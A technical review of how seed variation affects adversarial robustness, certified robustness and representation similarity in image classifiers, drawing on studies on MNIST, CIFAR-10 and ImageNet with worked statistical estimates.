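Paiton and colleagues trained ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks with five seeds each. The solver could find a similar number of directions for every seed. They found that boundary distances vary less across seeds than across images, but they based this on successive changes to just one image. They also write that curvature was consistent across seeds on two datasets, but the seed comparisons they present are all on MNIST and don't include curvature.

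The paper also reports how much its estimate of average boundary distance varies with the random directions sampled. For one CIFAR-10 image, the average distance was 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007 across ten seeds, each of which determined the 100 directions sampled. The small deviation shows that 100 directions are enough to estimate the average distance in that subspace. Because the network was the same every time, the deviation doesn't measure how far the boundary would move if someone retrained the network with a different seed.

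To see what the five-seed comparison implies, we can divide the boundary distance for image x and seed s into four parts:

d(x, s) = m + a(x) + b(s) + e(x, s)

Here m is the overall average, a(x) is the part that depends on the image, b(s) is a shift that affects every image in one network, and e(x, s) is specific to one image in one network. If the parts are independent, the variances are:

- Across seeds, for one image: Var(b) + Var(e)
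- Across images, for one seed: Var(a) + Var(e)
- Across seeds, for the average of N images: Var(b) + Var(e)/N

Suppose distances to the boundary average 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across images and 0.02 across seeds. If all of the seed variation is specific to each image, the average over 100 images has a standard deviation of 0.002 across seeds. The distances in two networks that differ only in seed then have a correlation of 1 − 0.02²/0.04², or 0.75, so largely the same images are easy to attack in both. But an image 0.12 from the boundary in one network could easily be 0.10 or 0.14 away in the other, which is enough to change whether an attack of a fixed length succeeds.

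If the seed instead shifts all distances together, the average has a standard deviation of 0.02, ten times as large. Measurements on one image can't distinguish these cases. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the lengths follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

### Why the large contrasts are safe

The main result would hold even in the less favourable case, because a shift of 0.02 is small compared with the gap between 0.11 and 0.84. Repeated training runs on CIFAR images also suggest that averages vary little between runs. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a smaller WideResNet adversarially ten times on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 levels.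 In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), five runs of a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes averaged 22.31% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points.

Accuracy under attack is roughly the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that lie farther from the decision boundary than the attack can reach. If this accuracy barely changes with the seed, the share of such images barely changes either. Not every measure of robustness is this stable, since Le and Cao found that certified robustness on MNIST varied by tens of points between seeds.

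Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each setting and kept the one that did better under attack on separate validation images, so the WideResNet-70-16 is not quite a random choice of seed. The better of two random draws is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the advantage is at most about 0.13 points, which is negligible here.

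One seed per network is much weaker evidence for small differences. Paiton and colleagues used entropy to measure the variety of wrong classes around each image, where a higher value means a more even mix. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 and for six in the WideResNet. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the WideResNet. With one network of each kind and ten cat images, this discrepancy could come from architecture, training settings, seed or the choice of images.

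### Equal distances in different directions

The MNIST check compares the lengths of changes and the number of directions, but not the directions themselves. Two networks trained with different seeds could have boundaries at similar distances along 50 directions each, yet share none of those directions. The low transfer of the smallest adversarial changes makes this plausible.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect it. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) considers training data that occupy only part of the input space. In the remaining directions, a network's sensitivity depends mainly on its random starting weights. The paper proves that two fully connected, two-layer networks with different starting weights have almost uncorrelated input gradients in those directions. Convolutional networks may behave differently, and BenShmuel's finding that adversarial directions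 can align after one training step suggests that the training procedure matters too.

### From MNIST to CIFAR-10

Paiton and colleagues found some large differences between MNIST and CIFAR-10, although they describe the results as largely consistent. In an ordinary MNIST network, a change of length 2 in the nearest direction reduced accuracy from 98.59% to 1.77%, while a change of the same length in the tenth direction left it at 93.55%. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a change one-eighth as long caused errors on most images even in the tenth direction. The boundary is therefore much closer on CIFAR-10 and stays close in many more directions.

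Even in six-dimensional subspaces around MNIST images, the ordinary network's boundary was outside the valid pixel range about 90% of the time. The solver found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the MNIST images, compared with 50 for every CIFAR-10 image, so a check on MNIST can't show whether the later CIFAR-10 directions are stable across seeds.

MNIST's simple images may also make robust networks trained from different seeds look more alike than they would on photographs. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white, and only 6% fall between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes most changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it made an ordinary network about as robust as a leading adversarially trained one. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model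 on MNIST* (2018) also found that a leading defence did little better than rounding. Adversarial training might lead networks from every seed to learn a similar threshold on MNIST, but such a threshold would not work on CIFAR-10. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three architectures on both datasets and found the MNIST networks more robust in almost every case.

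Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) give more direct evidence about seeds in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*. They trained ten randomly initialised networks for each setting on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They estimated how much of the decision boundary lies in a region by sampling random points and counting how many were within a tiny distance of the boundary. For convolutional networks, the measurements near the boundary between two classes were "considerably more noisy" on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets. The CIFAR-10 experiments used an extra convolutional layer and a smaller sampling region around each point, so the dataset may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that networks trained with different seeds vary as little on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST.

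### A sufficient check

A better check would be to train three to five CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in seed for each training method, and run the full analysis on the same 100 images in every network. A few seeds are enough because each image can be compared with itself across networks. With five seeds and 100 images, there are 400 degrees of freedom for estimating how much a typical image's distance varies between seeds. That is enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 4% if the images vary independently. The estimate of any shift common to all images would be rough because it would have only four degrees of freedom. The researchers should publish the distance for every image and seed, not only the averages.

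They should also compare the directions, but matching the axes one by one would be misleading. Because the distances grow so slowly, a slight shift in the boundary could swap the third and fourth directions without changing the subspace they span. Principal angles avoid this problem by comparing whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already matched. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) used the average cosine of these angles to compare subspaces of weight space from independently trained networks, with random subspaces as a baseline.

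For two random 50-dimensional subspaces of CIFAR-10's image space, the average cosine would be about 0.11, and for identical subspaces it would be 1. But random subspaces are a weak baseline, because adversarial changes to different images may share general patterns such as smooth patches of colour. A stricter baseline would compare the subspaces around different images in one network. Repeating the search on the same network from different starting points would show how much of the variation comes from the solver.

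The most practical test would be to follow one network's 50 directions in a network trained with a different seed and measure the distance to the boundary. If the distances are similar in both networks, an analyst can use one to find the other's weak directions. If they are much longer in the second network, the two may be equally robust on average but have different weak points.

A well-funded laboratory can afford such a check. Paiton and colleagues used published networks from other groups, so extra seeds would require new training runs. Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained a 28-layer WideResNet in about an hour and a half on 32 specialised processor cores, and their WideResNet-70-16 reached its best accuracy in about four hours. Five seeds of the larger network would take about 20 hours on the same hardware.

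## Certified robustness that varies widely between seeds

When researchers measure robustness by attacking adversarially trained networks, the average barely changes between seeds. Certified robustness can vary far more, as it did across the ten MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained to almost the same accuracy. Their results are the strongest evidence against treating one seed as representative, although the variation may have more to do with how hard the networks are to verify than with where their boundaries lie.

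### How a verifier works

A verifier tries to prove that the prediction is the same for every image x′ in a box around the original image x, where no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. If y is the class the network predicts for x, the verifier calculates a lower bound on

f_y(x′) − f_j(x′)

for each other class j. If all of these bounds are above zero, no change within the box can alter the prediction.

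ReLU makes the calculation difficult because its graph has a kink at zero. Suppose a neuron's input z can take any value from −1 to 3 as the image varies within the box. The verifier encloses the neuron's graph between two straight lines, 0.75(z + 1) above and αz below, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Straight lines are easy to combine from layer to layer, but they bound the graph loosely. At z = 0, for example, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 when the true output is 0. This slack builds up over the layers, and the final bound can fall below zero even if the network is robust.

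Le and Cao used α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won again in 2026. The program first adjusts the slopes α to make the bounds as tight as possible. If that isn't enough, it picks a neuron whose input could have either sign and handles the positive and negative cases separately. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds improve. Repeating this can eventually settle the question, but k splits can create up to 2ᵏ cases, so the program may reach its time limit before finding a proof or a counterexample.

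### Ten seeds on two datasets

Le and Cao trained ten copies of ResNet4, a small residual network, on MNIST and another ten on a dataset from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for recognising frost in images of the surface of Mars. They stopped each training run when test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars frost. The final accuracies had standard deviations of 0.057 and 0.198 percentage points, respectively.

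They then tried to certify every network on 100 inputs at several values of ε, allowing five minutes per proof. They also certified the networks on a second test set and correlated the two sets of scores. The table's "limit" is the largest standard deviation possible for the given mean if each input's outcome were independent of the others.

| Dataset | ε | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Limit if independent (points) | Correlation between test sets (%) |
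|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 3.9 | 98.9 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 5.0 | 98.6 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 96.6 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 83.4 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 41.6 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 31.1 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 45.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 57.6 |
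| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 73.3 |

A standard deviation of 28.9 points is as large as if each network's score were drawn uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. Two such MNIST networks would typically differ by about 41 points. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 20 points.

### Shifts shared by many inputs

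The MNIST deviations are five to six times the limit for independent inputs, so a seed must make many inputs easier or harder to certify at the same time. If every input had the same probability of being certified, the variance formula used earlier for test accuracy would imply a correlation of about one third between any two inputs at ε = 0.007. By contrast, Jordan found that errors on ordinary test images were almost independent. With a correlation of one third, the standard deviation would still be above 28 points with 10,000 inputs, so testing more images hardly helps.

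The shared shift also explains why MNIST networks that scored well on one test set scored well on the other. A developer could train ten networks, certify each on 100 images and choose the best, and that network should keep nearly all of its advantage on new images of the same kind.

On Mars frost, most of the deviations are close to the limit, so the choice of inputs could explain much of the spread. At ε = 0.0006, for example, the independent part accounts for up to two thirds of the variance. The remaining third would produce a correlation of about 32% between two test sets of 100 inputs, and Le and Cao measured 31.1%. On a test set of that size, the best of ten networks would typically score about 9 points above average, but only about 3 of those points would remain on new inputs.

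These correlations are imprecise because each comes from ten networks. For the measured correlation of 31.1%, a 95% interval runs from about −40% to 79%. The limit also assumes that all inputs are equally likely to be certified. Some are probably easier to certify than others, in which case independent outcomes would vary less and the shared part would be larger. The Mars frost results therefore fit a moderate shared shift, but they show much less dependence on the seed than the MNIST results, where the dependence was nearly total.

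### A fixed size magnifies small shifts

On MNIST, the average certified share falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or by about 30 points for every 0.001. A different seed could therefore change a network's certified share at 0.007 by about 30 points if it shifted the largest certifiable ε of every image by 0.001. That shift is a quarter of one grey level when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

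A simple model gives numbers close to the MNIST figures in the table. It assumes that the largest certifiable ε follows a bell curve across the images in one network, with a standard deviation of 0.00085, and that the centre of this curve varies between seeds around 0.0071, with the same standard deviation. The certified shares at the three sizes would then average 82%, 53% and 23%, with standard deviations across seeds of 21, 29 and 23 points. In this model, the standard deviation of the typical certifiable ε across seeds is only 12% of its mean, but that is enough to make the certified share at a fixed size almost unpredictable.

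Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, object to fixed perturbation sizes for a related reason. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy at one ε even if one tolerates much larger changes to most inputs than the other does. They propose finding the largest certifiable ε for each image and reporting the whole distribution. They did this for 12 ordinary, fully connected MNIST networks and found that 11 of the distributions were approximately log-normal, meaning the logarithm of ε followed a bell curve. The networks generally tolerated large changes to the same images, but there were clear exceptions.

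Such distributions would show whether a seed shifts every image's limit by a similar amount or mainly affects a few vulnerable images. The measurements would need to be finer than the study's, which tested MNIST at intervals of 0.002, a gap as wide as Le and Cao's entire range.

### Unproved inputs may still be robust

The shift between seeds could come from the decision boundary or from how hard the proofs are. Only a counterexample shows that the boundary passes through the box, and Le and Cao don't report how many uncertified inputs had one and how many were left undecided because the verifier ran out of time.

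On MNIST, the verifier probably timed out on most of the uncertified inputs. Le and Cao could certify only about half of their networks' inputs at 0.007. Changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.007 moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.007 × √784, or about 0.2. In Tramèr and colleagues' fully connected MNIST network, the boundary was 1.64 away on average along adversarial directions. If all the uncertified inputs had adversarial examples, the boundaries in Le and Cao's networks would have to be much closer to those inputs than 1.64.

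Other results from the same verifier, α,β-CROWN, support the same conclusion. Bosman and colleagues ran it on two ordinary convolutional networks for MNIST and allowed an hour per query. The average gap between the largest ε they could certify and the smallest at which they found an adversarial example was 0.012 for one network and 0.016 for the other. These gaps are six and eight times as wide as the range Le and Cao tested. For more than three quarters of the images, at least one query inside the gap ran out of time or memory.

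Two sibling networks with certified robustness of 25% and 85% could therefore have boundaries at about the same distance from most images. The 25% network might have more neurons whose inputs could have either sign, which would give the verifier more cases to check. The number of such neurons also grows with ε, so proofs could suddenly start to time out as the box expands. Running a strong attack on the uncertified inputs would help to show whether the gap comes from the boundaries or from the difficulty of verification. If the attack rarely succeeded, the networks would differ mainly in how easy they are to verify.

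The stopping rule is another possible cause. Some seeds reach 99.4% accuracy sooner than others, so the networks may have trained for different lengths of time, and further training could change how easy they are to verify. Training every network for the same number of epochs might reduce the variation. The rule may also have made the accuracies more alike, although Summers and Dinneen's MNIST networks had a similarly small spread of 0.046 points.

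Whatever its cause, the spread matters to anyone who relies on certificates. A proof remains valid for the network that was verified, but an engineer who retrains that network with a new seed cannot assume that the individual proofs or the overall score will carry over.

### How the spread compares with published gains

Le and Cao also looked at improvements in certified robustness claimed by 11 papers, none of which gave confidence intervals. The two largest improvements were 9.85 and 8.5 points. Based on a chi-square test, the standard deviation across seeds for MNIST was almost certainly greater than both. For Mars frost, it was significantly greater than 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not significantly greater than 9.85 (p = 0.17).

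The Mars frost result is weak because it uses the largest of the six deviations, 11.8 points. The other five are at most 6.3 points, below both gains, and would shrink on a larger test set to the extent that the inputs vary independently. With 10,000 inputs, that independent variation would contribute at most 0.5 points.

A more serious objection is that Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while much of the literature they surveyed concerns networks designed or trained to be certifiable. Such networks can vary much less between seeds. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports results for MTL-IBP, a training method that includes provable bounds in its loss. With three seeds on MNIST, certified accuracy was 98.31 ± 0.06% at ε = 0.1 and 93.82 ± 0.21% at ε = 0.3. The larger perturbation is more than 40 times the size at which Le and Cao found a deviation of 28.9 points.

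Randomised smoothing also produces stable results. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from how often each class wins. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) compared several ways of training such classifiers on MNIST, with five seeds for each. The average certified radius varied by less than 0.5% between seeds for every method. Small shifts in the radii of individual images have little effect on this measure because it is an average distance, not the share of images that pass a fixed threshold.

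The large MNIST spread therefore doesn't show that the gains in those 11 papers are mostly noise. To find out, researchers would have to measure the variation for each method. They also need to avoid choosing a favourable seed, which can happen by accident. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reported certified robustness of 74% and 86.8% for two MNIST networks. Both figures turned out to be the best of ten seeds, because the researchers had tuned the training settings on the seed they reported. They judged the variation too small to change their conclusions.

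The pruning experiment in Le and Cao's *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* is a better example of a gain that seed variation could explain. They removed the smallest convolutional weights from their networks and retrained them to the same accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.007, networks with 40% of these weights removed had an average certified robustness of 59.7%, compared with 54.3% for the originals. They concluded that light pruning helps on MNIST. But with ten networks in each group and standard deviations of 27.1 and 28.9 points, the 5.4-point difference has a standard error of about 12.5 points.

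Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take more than 400 independently trained networks of each kind. Comparing each pruned network with its own original might require fewer networks, if pruned networks inherit their certified robustness from the originals. Heavy pruning has a much clearer effect, since removing 80% of the weights reduced the average to 16.6%.

### Robust accuracy under attack

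Attack-based measurements avoid the problem of unfinished proofs, though they can miss adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with more than twenty adversarial training methods, using three seeds for each, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack for five methods, with the standard deviation across seeds.

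| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |

The robust accuracy of PGD-AT, which finds each training attack in several small steps, varies by less than a quarter of a point between seeds. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, independent outcomes alone could produce a deviation of up to 0.5 points, so there is no sign of the shared shifts found in Le and Cao's MNIST networks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeds for attacks that alter only a few pixels.

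The other three methods save time by using a single large step, and some of them occasionally fail badly. The ELLE result on CIFAR-10 is consistent with two seeds at about 47% robust accuracy and one at about 3%. Under a weaker ten-step attack, the same networks averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, so that test would have hidden most of the failure. NuAT was stable on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, which is another reason for caution about Paiton and colleagues' use of an MNIST check to justify one seed per CIFAR-10 network.

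In catastrophic overfitting, a network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to stronger ones. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a single-step method on CIFAR-10 with four seeds. Two of the networks collapsed, while the other two had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 50.67 ± 0.08%. The average over all four was 29.1%, which is not close to the accuracy of any of them and implies an average of about 7.5% for the collapsed pair. Testing one surviving network would therefore have given a close estimate for the other survivor but overestimated the collapsed two by more than 40 points on average.

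Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal such a collapse. In a more detailed experiment with basic single-step training, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Knowing the seed isn't enough to predict which runs will fail either, because adding measurements to the training code changed the sequence of random numbers and therefore which seeds collapsed.

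Pan reduced the problem by keeping a running average of the weights and resetting the network to it whenever robustness on validation images fell by more than 8 points. Four seeds trained this way averaged 50.45 ± 0.20%, and none collapsed. But as Pan points out, four successes are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a researcher would need 59 seeds with no collapses.

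## Whether adversarial training makes networks more alike

When adversarial training works, networks trained with different seeds usually reach about the same robust accuracy. In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) made the much stronger claim that robust networks develop similar internal representations whatever their architecture or seed. If so, an analyst could study one robust network and apply the findings to all the others. Later work confirmed part of this claim but found that robust networks of different architectures agree less often on ordinary photographs than non-robust networks do.

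The universality hypothesis holds that all networks trained for a given task learn much the same features. Jones and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks fit this idea poorly. Under their modified universality hypothesis, adversarial training rules out so many solutions that networks with different designs converge on similar ones. The broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that representations become more alike as networks grow, even between image and text networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what such representations would converge to.

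### Images that keep only what a network uses

A network's representation of an image is the list of values in one of its layers, here the last layer before the class scores. To compare two networks, researchers pass the same images through both and store the values in matrices A and B, with one row per image and one column per neuron. They subtract each column's mean and calculate linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how strongly the neurons of one network correlate with those of the other:

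CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1, and reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change it.

In *a better index of similarity*, Jones reports that nine architectures trained on ImageNet had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary images. But correlated features can make networks look more alike than they are. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to cats' ears, and a neuron in another responds to cats' tails. Most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail, so the two neurons are strongly correlated even though they respond to different things.

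Jones and colleagues separated such features with inverted images. They adjusted the pixels of a starting image, such as a toucan, by gradient descent until the network's representation of it was close to that of a target image from another class, such as a cat. In the idealised example, inverting the tail network produces a toucan with a cat's tail. The image has no cat's ears, so the ear neuron in the other network doesn't respond. The nine architectures were much less similar on inverted images than on ordinary ones, and their similarity on inverted images rose with robustness.

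Some of that rise may follow from robustness itself. When Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich later made their own inverted images, those from ordinary networks looked almost exactly like the starting image. For example, a barely visible change gave an image of a toucan the representation of a cat. This is a kind of adversarial example, and such changes often fail to transfer between ordinary networks. Small changes have little effect on a robust network, so the inversion has to add visible parts of the cat, and other networks are more likely to respond to those. This is still useful evidence for robustness research, because it suggests that changes that strongly affect one robust network also tend to affect others.

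### A retest on three datasets

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested whether the claim extends to other datasets and to the networks' predictions. They compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet1k (the standard 1,000-class ImageNet), four on ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset) and seven on CIFAR-10. The robustness level ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the changes made to images during adversarial training. It ranged from 0 (ordinary training) to 3, or to 1 on CIFAR-10 because its images are smaller. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet input, a change of length 3, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about two grey levels.

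They compared pairs of networks at each level, using CKA and three other measures of similarity between representations. Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Jaccard similarity counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Representation topology divergence compares how the images cluster and connect.

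On ImageNet1k, representations became more similar on all four measures as robustness rose, which supported Jones and colleagues. On ordinary images from the other two datasets, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness. The ImageNet100 networks, unlike the CIFAR-10 networks, had similar representations at every level of robustness. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets.

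The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because several of those networks were weak. The ordinary ones ranged in accuracy from 81.5% to 94.2%, and a Wide ResNet-50-4 with 221 million weights scored 82.5%, well below a ResNet-18 with 11 million. The published ResNet-18 figures also seem to be out of order, since the version trained at ε = 0.25 resists attacks better than the versions trained at 0.5 and 1. The correlation was also missing on ImageNet100, which these problems don't affect.

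### Predictions on ordinary and inverted images

To compare predictions, Klabunde and colleagues used the agreement rate and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). JSD compares the full lists of class probabilities, p and q, that two networks assign to an image:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum over classes of p·log(p/m), and the JSD is 0 when the two lists of probabilities are identical. Two networks that disagree on the class can have a lower JSD than two that agree. If one network gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49%, and another gives the reverse, they disagree on the class, but their JSD is only 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one gives "cat" 99% and the other gives it 51%, they agree on the class, but their JSD is 0.27.

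Average agreement on ordinary images fell as robustness rose. Near-ties alone can't explain this, because the networks' predicted probabilities did not converge either. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) varied more from one pair of networks to another at higher robustness. On inverted images, the networks became more alike by both measures, though clear differences remained.

The networks in each of these pairs have different architectures, because each architecture appears only once per robustness level. The same is true of the nine-architecture comparison. If robust networks with different architectures had made the same predictions, networks that differ only in random seed would almost certainly have done so too. But the predictions differed across architectures. The retest therefore refutes the claim that one robust network can represent all the others, but leaves open whether it can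 represent those that differ from it only in seed.

### How much of the disagreement comes from lower accuracy

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and less accurate networks can disagree on more of them. Across the seven ImageNet1k architectures, average accuracy fell from 75.6% at ε = 0 to 63.0% at ε = 3. If disagreement between architectures equalled the error rate, as it roughly does for calibrated networks that differ only in their training seed, the lower accuracy alone would reduce agreement by about 13 points.

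Klabunde and colleagues considered this explanation by comparing the observed agreement with the limits set by the networks' accuracies. On ImageNet1k, these limits allow average agreement of 51% to 97% for the ordinary networks and 26% to 93% for the most robust ones. The observed values were not close to the upper limit, so the robust networks could have agreed more than they did. Relative to the possible range, agreement even rose slightly with robustness.

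This is enough to reject strict universality, but it doesn't show that adversarial training makes networks less alike beyond the effect of their lower accuracy. The relative rise isn't evidence of convergence either, because agreement would move from 54% to 55% of the way up the range even if its average just equalled the average accuracy. A better comparison would match ordinary and robust networks for accuracy, for example by training the ordinary ones on less data.

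### Similar representations with different boundaries

Why would networks with more similar representations disagree more often? The last layer gives class i the score wᵢ·r + bᵢ, where r is the representation of an image. The boundary between classes i and j therefore lies where

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·r + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0

CKA compares only r. The weights w and the offsets b don't enter into it, although they determine where the boundary lies.

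Suppose two networks have the same representation, which consists of two numbers, r₁ and r₂. Network A predicts "cat" when r₁ + 0.1r₂ is positive, and network B when r₁ − 0.1r₂ is positive. Both predict "cat" for an image at (2, 1), where the sums are 2.1 and 1.9, but they disagree about an image at (0.05, 1), where the sums are 0.15 and −0.05. If r₁ and r₂ follow independent bell curves centred on zero with equal spread, the networks disagree on 6.3% of images even though their CKA is exactly 1. If the spread of r₁ halves, more images lie close to the boundaries, and the disagreement doubles to 12.6% although neither last layer has changed. Something similar could happen in adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from typical images, but the networks' lower accuracy suggests that more images are ambiguous.

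Almudévar and Ortega (2026) state in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two representations with the same information about the images support the same predictions if both networks have perfect last layers. The networks' actual last layers may still give different answers. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that linear networks can also produce the same outputs from different representations, because one layer can compensate for changes in another.

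CKA also gives little weight to features that vary only slightly between images. If we delete some of a representation's principal components, which are its independent directions of variation, the CKA between the original and the reduced version is

√( Σ λ² over the components kept / Σ λ² over all components )

where λ is the variance along each component. Suppose that one component has a variance of 1 and ten others have a variance of 0.01 each. Deleting all ten gives a CKA of 0.9995, even if the last layer relied on them to tell cats from dogs.

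Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this weakness in BERT, a language model. They deleted components of its last layer, starting with the smallest, and had to remove 97% of them before CKA showed a larger difference than it did between two networks trained with different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the representation had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A high CKA between two such networks is therefore weak evidence that they classify alike.

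### Retraining only the last layer

To find the source of the disagreement, Klabunde and colleagues first measured how similar the most robust ImageNet1k networks' representations were, both for images the networks agreed on and for images they disagreed on. According to CKA and the other two global measures, the representations were more similar for the images the networks disagreed on. Jaccard similarity was lower for those images, but by less than one of the ten neighbours.

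They then removed the last layer of each robust network and trained a new one on the unaltered ImageNet images for 30 epochs, keeping all the other weights fixed. The networks with new last layers agreed more often than both the original robust networks and the ordinary ones, except in pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new layer performed poorly. The new layers were less accurate than the ones they replaced, so lower accuracy doesn't always reduce agreement.

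Klabunde and colleagues think the original last layers had not converged. Earlier layers tend to settle first, so the last layer may have little time to adapt to the final representation. Retraining the last layer on a fixed representation removes this problem because fitting a linear layer has no separate local optima where training could get stuck. If two representations differed only by a rotation, fully trained last layers would give identical predictions.

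This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the training data as well as the training time. The original layers learned from adversarial examples and the new ones from unaltered images, which could have made the new ones more alike. Retraining the last layers of ordinary networks in the same way would show whether the gain depends on robust representations. The retrained networks also lost some of their robustness, so an engineer can't use this method to make robust networks agree without giving up some of the benefit of adversarial training.

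### Two seeds with and without adversarial training

Networks that differ only in seed should resemble each other more than the networks in the retest. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures by how well adversarial examples transfer between them, and found that changing the initialisation affected similarity less than changing the architecture did.

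Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights in the ordinary way, and two more with adversarial training at ε = 1. For each pair, the researchers started from random pixels and created inverted images that one network represents in the same way as the original images. They then passed the inverted images through the other network. They measured shared invariance as the CKA between the second network's representations of the original and inverted images, which is high if the second network also represents the two sets similarly. The ranges in the table cover both directions, with each network in turn used to create the inverted images.

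| Comparison between two seeds | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CKA on ordinary images | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| Shared invariance | 0.56–0.61 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Same class predicted for inverted images (%) | 35–52 | 89–90 |
| Shared invariance, worst case | 0.06–0.09 | 0.08–0.10 |

CKA was slightly lower for the robust pair than for the standard pair on ordinary images, but much higher on inverted images. This is the best direct evidence that adversarial training makes networks trained with different seeds respond to the same features, although it comes from only one pair of each kind.

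For the last row, Nanda and colleagues chose inverted images that kept the first network's representation the same while changing the second network's as much as possible. Shared invariance fell almost to zero, even for the robust pair. So robust networks trained with different seeds share most of their invariances on inverted images not chosen to separate them, but someone with access to both networks can still find pairs of images that one represents alike and the other doesn't. The inverted images can be far from any photograph, so the result doesn't show that small adversarial changes would separate the networks just as easily.

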